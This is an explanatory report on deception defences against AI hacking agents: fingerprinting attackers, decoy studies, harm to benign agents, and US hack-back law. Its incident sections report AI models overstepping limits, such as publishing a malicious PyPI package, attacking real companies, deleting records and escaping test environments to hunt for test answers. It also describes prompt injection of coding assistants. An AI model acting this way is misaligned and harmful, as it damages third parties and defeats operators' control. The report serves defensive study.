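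$$\hat m=\arg\max_m \cos(f-\mu,\ T_m-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the stored fingerprints. Subtracting it removes what the models' writing has in common, so the comparison depends on the differences. To add a new model, the defender only needs a few examples of its writing.

The table shows how often each method picked the correct model out of 15. The ranges cover three versions of the test, including two in which the classifier had not seen the attacker's harness or type of task before. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

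| Trap | Stated name | Writing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Change-approval desk | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | – | – |

Most of the identification accuracy comes from agents stating their own names, which an operator can easily prevent. When the researchers told agents to give a particular false name, the accuracy of the stated name fell from 95% to 8%. A classifier based on the agents' writing still identified the right model in 77% of the runs where the agent lied. That test covered six models and one task, and the classifier did much better on it than in the main test even when no agent lied, so 77% may be too high an estimate for attackers in general.

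The researchers suggest believing a name only if it belongs to a model whose writing they have on file, which brought accuracy back up to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models that weren't on file. An operator who told DeepSeek to call itself Kimi would get past this rule. To catch this, the defender would have to compare the name with the writing every time and treat a mismatch as suspicious.

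The traps may also suit these 15 models better than others. An automated process refined each trap by running attacks with five of the models, asking the agents afterwards what had made them suspicious, and revising the design. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier method, Trace, which identified the model family from shell commands alone in 98% of sessions. But Trace had to distinguish only seven models, one per family, in a single scenario.

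### Identifying the harness

The harness affects an agent's writing much less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues identify the harness by its technical behavior instead. Their trap imitates a control system for a group of servers and displays a log containing three leaked credentials. Some harnesses hide parts of anything that looks like a secret before the model sees it. Hermes Agent, for example, keeps the first six and last four characters of certain keys and replaces the middle with dots. If an agent tries to log in with a key shortened in exactly that way, the defender can infer that it runs in Hermes Agent. If it uses a whole key that both Hermes Agent and OpenClaw would have shortened, it probably runs in neither.

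The trap then delays one reply for 150 seconds. After a time limit that varies by harness, some harnesses stop a slow command, while others leave it running and let the model carry on. The trap also checks whether the agent's requests arrive together or one after another. Each observation rules out some harnesses until, ideally, one remains.

A set of rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs across Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. The researchers wrote the rules from the harnesses' source code before running the attacks, which makes the figure more convincing. Clear-cut observations settled 44% of the runs and were never wrong. Another 47% depended on weaker clues, which a model can spoil by setting its own time limit or running a command in the background. Only Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, so some behaviour that seems to come from that harness could come from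 the model.

The four harnesses didn't include ARTEX, which is a significant gap because many known attacks have used it. The researchers have put some traps online, though, and say these have recorded real attack attempts. One came from DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which they had considered when designing the traps. There are still few such findings. If larger deployments work, a defender could choose traps to suit the particular attacker, which would be useful because Tracebit's results varied so much across combinations of model and harness.

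### Detection compared with prevention

Identifying an intruder doesn't stop its attack. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tried to measure what deception adds once the owner has fixed the weakness an attacker would use, a comparison most tests of deception leave out. The target was a fake service holding invented records, with a debugging page that leaked the real key to them.

The first study left the leak in place and added decoys beside it, including a backup file with a fake key and an old internal service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, read the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each of two kinds of decoy, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

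His second study used an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and compared three setups in 20 sessions each. In the deception setup, when a client used the fake key, the service refused that client's requests for 15 minutes.

| Setup | Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening alone | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
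| Hardening and deception | Gives a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The sessions were matched in sets of three with the same starting conditions. All 20 pairs of undefended and fully defended sessions differed in the same direction. If the defence had made no difference, each of those pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, so the chance of such a one-sided result would be

$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}\approx 1.9\times10^{-6}$$

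In the study, adding deception to hardening did not change the theft rate. In the one session where the attacking model wasn't cut off, it read the fake key but sent a different, invalid one, then kept requesting a page that didn't exist until its turns ran out.

The result is a good reason to fix known leaks before adding decoys. But the test couldn't have shown decoys preventing any further theft, because hardening had removed the service's one planted weakness and already reduced theft to zero. Real systems usually also have flaws that their owners don't know about. In those systems, cutting off an attacker who has used a fake key could prevent a later theft through another route, as when the Gingerbread House diverted ARTEX from flaws that its planning agent had missed. A fairer test would leave a second, undisclosed weakness open in both defended setups.

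Deception can prevent an attack in this way only if the response is fast enough. The third study tested the response on Google's cloud service, using OpenCanary, a free honeypot program. A scripted attacker that already had a valid key logged in to the honeypot. The alarm went to the service's gateway, which refused the attacker's next request for the records at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. Another client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded. The gateway also rejected forged and repeated alarms, which an attacker could otherwise use to shut out legitimate clients.

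That study did not involve a language model, and the 303-millisecond delay was measured only once. Still, the delay is tiny compared with the minutes that agents usually need, so even a much slower automatic response would often be quick enough. Tracebit's decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of its 951 runs, but a warning may achieve nothing if someone has to read it before any response begins. The FBI now recommends containing such attacks automatically, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*.

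All three studies used one invented target, and the AI attackers in the first two were small models run on a local computer. The second study also told the agent which pages to try, so it mainly tested whether the agent would use the bait rather than whether it would find it. Where a study recorded no thefts in 20 sessions, the true theft rate could still be as high as 16%.

### Where bait has to be

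The model in the first study found a working key almost immediately and had no reason to look further, so it may have ignored the decoys without being especially cautious. When Ghifiardi put the fake key where the real one had been, the second model used it in nearly every session. The models and tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a plausible explanation is that bait is harder to avoid when it lies on an attacker's route rather than beside it.

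That seems to conflict with Tracebit's November tests, in which ARTEX touched a decoy in all 59 runs. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the six models, and about 12.5 minutes for Astra. The difference is probably in how widely the agents searched. Suppose that 5% of the items on a network are decoys and an agent opens items at random. The chance that it opens $k$ items without touching a decoy is roughly

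$$(1-0.05)^k$$

If 5% of items are bait and an agent chooses at random, its chance of avoiding all the bait is about 74% if it opens six items and 0.6% if it opens 100. Real agents don't choose at random. An agent that has to explore will probably meet bait placed almost anywhere, but one with a short route to its goal will only meet bait on that route.

Bait is especially hard for an agent to avoid during its first scan of a network, because the scan may contact every machine. *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026) describes a decoy connected to a firewall, which blocked an AI agent's address on its first scan. This was a single demonstration by a company that sells the decoy. On a real network, the same setup could also block a harmless scanner.

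The Honeyquest figures also can't show how much placement matters, because the questionnaire put the bait directly in front of every model. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) quotes Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, as saying that "well-placed deception" and a process for reacting to it can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". Both conditions are hard to meet, and Antani also said that capable attackers may recognise the deception.

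As a rule, the freight company could leave a fake key wherever it removes a real one. Attackers who look for that kind of leak will find the bait first, much as a honey-patch catches people trying a flaw that the owner has already fixed. But the company's own AI agents may look in the same places. In a further test by Ghifiardi, a legitimate agent took the fake key even though it already had the right one.

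## Harm to benign agents and to owners of hijacked machines

The legitimate agent that took the fake key was one of six AI agents in a test by Ghifiardi. Its job was to export records, and its instructions contained the correct key. The other five were attackers with roles such as scouting or stealing credentials, and all six ran on the same small model. The legitimate agent opened the debugging page, found the fake key and used it instead of its own, so the gateway cut it off. The gateway also cut off four attackers, so one in five of the agents it stopped was legitimate.

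This happened in a single run. In another run, with a somewhat larger model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, but it also failed to export the records. The test can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it exposes a weakness in the old premise that legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy. That premise assumes users do only what they were told, and an AI agent may look for a shortcut.

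### Who else might meet a trap

Crawlers, which copy web pages for search engines and AI companies, also collect hidden text. A crawler that only copies pages can't act on the text, but a model that reads the copy later can. In the trial of invisible instructions on a public website, presumably harmless agents responded to them. A refusal trigger on the freight company's home page could also stop a customer's assistant from summarising the page, although no published case seems to document this.

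Injected instructions can do more harm through coding assistants, because these can run commands on a programmer's computer. Suppose a programmer at the freight company asks an assistant to tidy up some old settings files, and one file contains an instruction meant for hacking agents. If the assistant follows it, the company could compromise its own machine. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an assistant hijacked by a web page it had only been asked to summarise.

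Authorised testers will exploit decoys because their clients hired them to exploit weaknesses. If a tester's agent reports a planted secret as genuine, as ARTEX sometimes did, the client could try to fix a flaw that doesn't exist. If the router moves a tester to a shadow copy, the tester may never examine the real application. A counterstrike would be worse, since a tester's computer may hold findings about other clients. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning hijacked a security testing tool, but only in their own experiments.

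The defender's own AI tools are also at risk. CHeaT plants some of its text in log files, which a company may also search with a language model for signs of an intruder. A refusal trigger could stop that model during an investigation, and a false log entry about old encryption software could lead it to investigate the wrong problem. The documented attempts to disrupt defenders' AI tools in this way come from malware authors.

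An accident during a safety test provides the clearest evidence that a booby-trapped file can compromise a bystander. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to attack a fictional company. The model found that the target's setup instructions named a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the package stayed there for about an hour.

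Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the scanner's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. A defender would leave the file on a decoy and wait rather than attack as Claude did, but the file works the same way on any program that opens it, including a malware scanner.

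### What exploiting a decoy proves

In their work on Mantis, Pasquini and colleagues assume that anyone who exploits a decoy is malicious. Several incidents in 2026 count against that assumption, because AI models broke into real systems that nobody had directed them to attack.

The PyPI incident was one of three that Anthropic disclosed in July. In each, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and using SQL injection. Ghifiardi's bait and Mantis's web decoy imitate these weaknesses, so the model might well have triggered both. The model eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped.

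Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company's systems as real. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic reported that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

OpenAI's models behaved similarly. One exploited a real website whose domain happened to match the name of a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Honeytokens are designed to look like this kind of exposed credential. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 runs.

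These agents were doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards off, so their behaviour may not be typical. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are less severe but perhaps more relevant to a company with a public website. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in other cases it bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of giving up. An agent doing an ordinary task could exploit a decoy for the same reason.

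Agents that stray can look hostile without exploiting anything. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Far less activity on a honeypot would have looked like an attack to its owner.

Not all of this was innocent error. Anthropic first described its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but its September assessment found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. SecurityWeek reports that in a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus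 4.6, 87% of the model's reasoning treated its targets as part of the exercise and only 1% raised the possibility of an unrelated victim. Nobody had asked for these break-ins, but the models put other people's systems at risk to finish a task.

An agent's reasons matter fairly little to a defender deciding whether to cut off a client. Opus 4.7 did real damage, and two of the three organisations in the July report hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. A honeytoken might have warned them. Exploiting a decoy is good evidence that a client is acting without permission, which is enough to justify blocking it. It is much weaker evidence that a criminal owns the computer at the other end. A counterstrike against one of these agents would have hit a machine used for safety testing.

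### How many of those caught are benign

A trap that rarely catches benign agents can still catch a lot of them if most visitors are benign. Take an invented example in which 1,000 AI agents visit the freight company's website and 20 are malicious. A trap catches 95% of the malicious agents and 1% of the others. That makes 19 malicious agents and about 10 benign ones, so the benign share of those caught is

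$$\frac{0.01\times 980}{0.95\times 20+0.01\times 980}=\frac{9.8}{28.8}\approx 34\%$$

The share of caught agents that are benign depends heavily on how many of the visiting agents are malicious. If the company put the same trap deep inside its private network, where perhaps half of all unexpected agents are malicious, only about 1% of those caught would be benign.

Researchers have barely measured the false-positive rate for real AI visitors. Roh and colleagues ran a simple crawler against the Gingerbread House after each of 117 attacks by ARTEX. The router classified the crawler as normal in 115 runs and as a suspect in two, both on an application whose broken links produced a burst of "not found" errors. The router never classified it as a confirmed attacker, so the crawler always stayed on the real application.

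That is encouraging, but zero in 117 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, even if the runs were independent. At 3%, around 60% of the agents caught in the example above would be benign. The crawler was also an easy case because it only followed links within the site, whereas a customer's AI agent might log in, search, upload files or use an API. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent had a key, a goal and a choice of ways to reach that goal, and agents like that are probably much more likely to take bait.

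### Attacks through other people's computers

Attackers often send their traffic through machines they have taken over, so that the target's logs show an innocent party's address. Such a machine may only relay messages while the agent runs elsewhere, or the attacker may run commands on it, which also gives access to anything it can reach.

An AI agent carried out one documented campaign of this kind during a test at OpenAI. It escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it spent five days breaking into multiple outside computers to get into Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers to the test. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the models involved also entered customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services. If Hugging Face had attacked the computers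 the intrusion came through, it could have hit the agent's other victims.

State-backed groups also exploit intermediaries. After Storm-0940 compromised ConnectWise, a customer tracing suspicious activity might have found that it came from its own IT supplier.

Which machine a counterstrike hits depends on where the agent's commands run. Suppose an attacker runs the agent on a rented server and uses a hijacked computer at a dental clinic as a relay. The agent fetches a booby-trapped backup from a freight company through the clinic's computer but opens it on the rented server, so the hidden code runs there. Here the trap is safer for the clinic than a conventional hack-back, which would target the address in the freight company's logs, which is the clinic's.

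If the agent is working from the clinic's computer, the same backup opens there. The freight company now has access to a machine full of patient records, and shutting it down could stop the clinic from seeing patients. Even after getting in, the company might not realise its mistake, because it would find hacking tools alongside clinic files, much as it would on a hacker's own computer with stolen files.

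Milder defences can also harm the clinic, but less seriously. Blocking its address would lock it out of the freight company's website until someone removed the block. If the attacker is using a stolen model key, a tarpit can add to the key owner's bill. A false password that sets off an alarm harms neither the clinic nor the key's owner.

### Safeguards

The freight company's own AI tools are the easiest for it to protect, because it knows what it has planted. It could remove the planted text from its logs before a model reads them, and tell the tools' operators which passwords are fake. The list of decoys would need protection, much like the honeychecker's records, since an intruder who found it could avoid them all. Authorised testers can agree with the company in advance that it will switch off any defence that runs code on the testers' machines. These measures don't help with visitors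 the company doesn't know.

Waiting for an exploit before responding should spare most crawlers and people who wander in by mistake. How well this protects them depends on what counts as an exploit, and Mantis's FTP decoy requires only an anonymous login. CHeaT plants text in pages and files without such a check, so every model that reads them is exposed to it. The check also fails to protect benign agents that stray into real hacking, as the research model did with SQL injection.

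An explicit notice might stop some of those agents. When Anthropic reran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A decoy could therefore tell visitors, before they reach anything worth exploiting, that outsiders have no permission to continue. Many real login pages carry similar warnings, so the notice needn't give the decoy away. It probably wouldn't stop every straying agent, given how much evidence Mythos 5 disregarded. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on a decoy.

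Reversible responses limit the harm from the mistakes that remain. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as a strong but inconclusive sign, and his gateway's block expires after 15 minutes. In the example with 1,000 visitors, about ten benign agents would be blocked for 15 minutes so that the company could interrupt 19 attackers. That seems reasonable, but compromising ten innocent people's computers would not be. An attacker can resume when the block ends, though. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, three attacking agents sent 58 more requests after the gateway cut them off, some several minutes later, so someone should review the case before the block expires.

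Sending a client to a shadow copy can be hard to reverse. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a client back, and they advise operators to expect some false positives and keep a way to release people. Suppose the router wrongly diverts a customer's AI agent, which then books a shipment on the copy. The agent gets a confirmation, but the booking exists only in the copy's storage and no lorry arrives. A block would have produced an error that the customer could complain about. To undo the mistake, the company would have to release the agent, find the booking and transfer it to the real system.

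Narrow scope means cutting off only the client that took the bait. In Study 4 every agent had a signed identity, so the gateway could stop one without affecting the rest. In a run with scripted clients, the legitimate client exported its records before and after the gateway stopped four attackers. A public website can often identify a client only by its network address, which a whole office may share. Ghifiardi warns that blocking an address can affect everyone behind it. Signed identities would work for a company's own agents and its partners' agents, but unknown visitors won't have them.

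Human approval is too slow for the initial block. Ghifiardi's gateway stopped three attacking agents 39 to 59 seconds after they received the bait, and a person who had to read the alert first would rarely act that quickly. A temporary automatic block that a person can choose to extend avoids most of the problem.

A counterstrike needs human judgement much more, but it's hard to include. A booby-trapped file runs when an agent opens it, so a person can approve it only when planting it, before anyone knows whose computer it will run on. Someone could still decide what happens after the connection opens, but by then the code has already run on a stranger's machine, and the defender may have to search that machine to find out whether its owner is another victim.

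## What the law allows defenders to do

Searching that machine could itself be a crime. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030), has no exception for victims who break into their attackers' computers. But the CFAA doesn't prohibit misleading an intruder, so a company that does this only on its own system probably doesn't violate it.

Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, offer a similar rule of thumb: actions inside an organisation's own network are generally allowed, and actions that reach beyond it carry legal risk. The rule is hard to apply to text planted for AI agents, because the text sits on the defender's server but is meant to affect a program elsewhere.

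### From decoys to counterstrikes

| Defence | Where it takes effect | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| False data, honeypots, honeytokens | The defender's system | Lawful |
| Tarpits | The defender's system, though the attacker loses time and money | Probably lawful |
| Refusal triggers | The attacker's model | Probably lawful |
| Tracking beacons | The computer that opens a stolen file | Disputed |
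| Code that gives access or does damage | The attacking agent's machine | Probably illegal without government authority |

The entries for tarpits and refusal triggers are inferences from the wording of the CFAA, because no court seems to have ruled on either. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* classes honeypots as permissible if they stay within the owner's system. Entrapment is a defence for people whom the government induced to commit a crime, so it doesn't normally apply to a private company's decoy server.

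Fake passwords carry less legal risk than beacons because their alarm goes off on the company's own login server. A beacon is a link or piece of code in a file that contacts the company when someone opens the file, wherever the file is. Raghavan and colleagues consider beacons lawful on the company's network but warn that a beacon could violate the CFAA if it keeps reporting after a theft. Aspen Digital calls beacons "likely impermissible". The lawyer John Carlin, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, puts them in a "grayer area" and sees more risk if the defender uses one to cause damage.

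Whether a beacon is legal may depend on how it works. A document that loads a picture from the freight company's website makes the thief's computer send an ordinary web request, which reveals its network address. A program that searches the thief's computer for its owner's name looks much more like unauthorised access.

Refusal triggers could cause "damage" under the CFAA, which defines it as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that the freight company sent the text to make the attacker's program unavailable. The company could answer that the agent requested the text, that nothing on the attacker's computer changed, and that the model's developer trained it to refuse. The company seems to have the better argument, especially if the operator can restart the agent straight away.

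The Act might count some of the costs a tarpit runs up as "loss", but a loss creates liability only if it results from a violation. If the attacker used a stolen model key, the key's owner would probably have no claim against the defender under the Act for the bill unless the tarpit involved unauthorised access or damage. Defenders have worried about other laws, though. Tom Liston stopped distributing LaBrea in 2003 because he feared an Illinois law on concealing the source of communications might cover it.

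Tricking an agent into revealing information is also legally safer than using that information. Aspen Digital thinks defenders can probably obtain information by deception through public channels or their own systems, but that using it to log in to a hacker's account would probably be illegal. Using a decoy to ask an agent which model it runs on is therefore fairly safe. AgentTrap's request for an API key is riskier, because the agent may have to fetch the key from its operator's computer. Using the key to read the operator's account would be riskier still.

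### A counterstrike under the CFAA

Suppose an attacking agent opens a booby-trapped backup from the freight company's decoy server, and code hidden in it connects back to the company. An employee uses the connection to list the files on the agent's machine, then shuts down the attacker's control panel. These actions closely match two of the Act's offences.

| Offence | Element | In this example |
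|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Intentionally accessing a computer | The company designed the file to open a connection, and the employee used it |
| Unauthorised access | Lacking authorisation | The computer's owner never agreed |
| Unauthorised access | Obtaining information from a protected computer | The employee got a list of files |
| Damage | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | The employee sent the shutdown command |
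| Damage | Intentionally causing damage without authorisation | The control panel became unavailable |

A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. A computer abroad qualifies if its use affects US commerce or communication. The definition therefore covers practically any computer an attacker would use against an American company, including the attacker's own.

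If the employee had only listed the files, the company might have avoided the damage offence, but the access offence would still apply. Mantis runs a test command when its connection opens, and NebuSec's honeypot collects basic information before it disconnects, so both could obtain information within seconds. The damage offence doesn't require access, so a file that wiped the attacker's disk without contacting the freight company could still violate it.

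A first access offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage. Intentional damage carries up to ten years if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least \$5,000 in a year or any actual or potential impairment of someone's medical care.

The second of these could matter if the agent was running on the dental clinic's hijacked computer, because the clinic could sue the freight company over interrupted treatment. The company's belief that it was fighting a hacker probably wouldn't help much, because it intended to enter whichever computer opened the file and had no permission from anyone entitled to give it.

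The Act also punishes attempts, so the company might face some risk even if nobody opened the file. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company intended, and a file designed to open a hidden connection would be strong evidence.

In its 2018 guidance, the Justice Department tells victims of cyber incidents not to access, damage or impair another system that appears to be involved in an attack, whatever their motive. It warns that doing so is probably illegal and that the system may belong to another victim. The guidance isn't law, and US prosecutors don't seem to have publicly charged any company for hacking back against its attacker. That may make prosecution seem unlikely, but it also means courts haven't answered the hardest legal questions.

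### The argument that the attacker ran the code

A defender's best argument is probably that the attacker caused the access. Aspen Digital describes how this might work for a trap inside a stolen file. The attacker moved the file to its own computer, so the victim could deny intentionally accessing that computer or knowingly transmitting the trap's code. The argument depends on the victim sending no commands after the file left its network.

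With an AI agent, the defender could add that the operator had given the agent permission to run programs. On this argument, nobody broke through a security barrier, because the agent took a file it had no right to take and opened it itself.

This argument is strongest when the agent finds and takes a file on its own. It is weaker for Mantis, whose server sends the agent instructions to download and run the hidden command. It is weaker still for Baldur's test on ARTEX, in which the server showed the agent a harmless script and later substituted a hostile one. A defender who sends a command through a reverse shell also undermines the argument. NebuSec's successful runs all involved such commands, so they would fail Aspen Digital's condition.

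The main reply is that running malicious software doesn't authorise its sender to enter the computer. People who spread such software often rely on the victim to run it, for example by opening an infected email attachment. Likewise, an operator who lets an agent run programs permits it to work for the operator, but doesn't permit the owners of the servers it attacks to enter the operator's computer. The agent can't consent for the operator, and even if it could, the defender got its cooperation by deception.

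A general provision of US federal criminal law also treats someone who wilfully causes another to commit an act as if they had committed it themselves. Courts have read the CFAA broadly. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose worm spread to other people's computers by itself. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), another appeals court held that an employee could cause a "transmission" by loading a program that erases files onto a laptop, whether from the internet or a disk.

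Neither case involved a thief who took the code, and that difference gives the defender's argument some merit. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued in a 2012 debate that victims might have authority to follow their stolen data onto a thief's computer. The law professor Orin Kerr replied that the CFAA protects computers, so owning the data doesn't give someone the right to enter the machine that holds it. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, said the traditional right to defend property might still apply.

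Aspen Digital mentions similar arguments based on self-help, the old rule that lets owners take limited, non-violent steps to recover stolen property. It also mentions the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Both arguments would support using a beacon more than launching a counterstrike. A company whose bait was a fake customer list has nothing to recover, and shutting down a computer goes well beyond finding out where a file went.

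A defender's good motive is unlikely to make unauthorized access legal. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a computer doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using it for an improper purpose. Aspen Digital infers that a proper purpose might be equally irrelevant when someone has no permission. No US court appears to have decided whether the owner of a booby-trapped file "accesses" an intruder's computer when the intruder, human or AI, opens the file.

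### Defensive measures under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly permits companies to operate "defensive measures" on their own systems, and on other organisations' systems with written consent. This permission applies despite any other law, so it can protect a measure that another statute might seem to forbid.

The broad definition in the U.S. Code (2020) includes any technique, applied to an information system, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. An exclusion, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions*, leaves out any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" someone else's system or information without consent.

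A honeypot or fake password easily meets the definition. A reverse shell doesn't, because it provides unauthorised access, even if the defender placed the trap on its own server. Refusal triggers and tarpits fall in between. They are meant to prevent or slow an attack, and a stopped agent or a larger bill may not amount to substantial harm. But a trap would be harder to defend if it ran up a huge bill on a model key stolen from an innocent person.

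The Act was still in force on 5 December 2026, under a temporary extension that lasts until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It had briefly expired during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Industry groups want Congress to renew the Act for ten years, but Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

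If the Act expires, ordinary decoys should remain lawful because the CFAA doesn't prohibit them. Defenders would lose the Act's express permission, which matters most in cases where the law is uncertain. Companies might also become more reluctant to share what they learn from their decoys, since the Act protects them from lawsuits over sharing information about threats.

### Attempts to permit hack-back

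The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act was the most detailed attempt to change the CFAA. Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced it in 2017, and Graves reintroduced it in 2019, but Congress never passed it. It would have exempted certain beacons from the CFAA and given victims a defence to prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify or monitor the attacker, or to disrupt a continuing attack. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first.

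The bill would have protected the use of some traps but not others. Its exemption for beacons did not cover code that destroyed data or intentionally created a back door, so it would have excluded a reverse shell. The separate defence might have covered a reverse shell, but it barred victims from destroying other people's data, limited what they could do on an intermediary's computer, and left innocent owners free to sue. The requirement to notify the FBI suits a planned operation better than a file that an attacker may open at any moment.

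Other lawmakers have tried to revive letters of marque, licences that once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them. The Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025, would let the president license private parties to act against foreign cybercriminals.

In August 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a programme through which vetted American companies can help attack foreign criminal groups online. His memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), doesn't mention letters of marque, but Hardy (2026) notes in *Missed the Marque* that news coverage soon called the participants "cyber privateers".

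The programme covers secret surveillance of a group's computers and operations to disrupt or destroy them. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must coordinate and approve every operation in writing. They can't approve one likely to cause death or serious injury. A company that unintentionally targets a computer in the United States must stop and notify the government. The departments can also require a company to post a bond of at least \$1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract.

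The memorandum doesn't permit the freight company to leave booby-trapped files for hackers. The directors would struggle to approve such a file as an operation against a particular group, because anyone might open it. Many ARTEX consoles also run on rented servers, some of which may be in the United States. The memorandum lets participating companies continue any other defensive activity that is already lawful, but it doesn't expand what counts as lawful.

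The programme also excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* notes that the groups presumed independent could include criminals who receive state support. Whether the programme covers a group like Storm-0940 would depend on what the government knows about the group's links to China.

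Lawyers disagree about how much protection participants get. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) interprets the memorandum as offering immunity from federal prosecution but not from civil suits. The memorandum contains no immunity clause and relies instead on the CFAA's exemption for lawfully authorised activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) says it is unclear how far that exemption extends to private companies. The exemption wouldn't protect companies from foreign hacking laws.

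Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the directors can approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that government staff, rather than the companies, might do the hacking. The directors had until 11 October to write detailed procedures. Four days after that deadline, DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that the government was still working to fill leadership posts and that payment and legal protections were unresolved.

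### Court orders

Companies can already act against an attacker's infrastructure by asking a court for permission, though this is slower. In 2013, Microsoft worked with the FBI under a civil seizure warrant to disrupt about 1,400 networks of infected computers. In 2020, a court order let it disable the addresses of servers controlling the Trickbot malware, and in 2025 another let it seize 338 websites used to steal Microsoft 365 passwords.

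The freight company could use evidence from its decoys in the same way, for instance to ask a court to order a hosting company to disconnect an ARTEX console. A judge can examine the evidence before anyone touches the computer, which reduces the risk of harming the dental clinic. An order would come far too late to stop an attack that an AI agent had already started, but it could still interrupt the operator's attacks on other targets if the operator hadn't moved to a new server by then.

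### Deterrence, attribution and escalation

Supporters of private hack-back argue that current defences don't deter attackers. On the Lawfare podcast, Brandon Wales, a former executive director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that existing tools "have not sufficiently worked" against ransomware and hostile states, which is why officials are considering hack-back. Attackers might give up some attacks if they risked being identified or losing their own servers.

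This seems less convincing for attacks by AI agents, whose operators may lose only an easily replaced container. A counterstrike that led to an arrest would be a much greater deterrent, but an arrest would normally require the police. No published study appears to have measured whether counterstrikes deter anyone.

Opponents worry most about hitting the wrong computer. Raghavan and colleagues point out that even acting against one rented virtual machine may affect other people who share its hardware. Supporters can reply that a booby-trapped file runs only where someone opens it, but that doesn't protect the owner of a hijacked computer if the attacker opens the file there.

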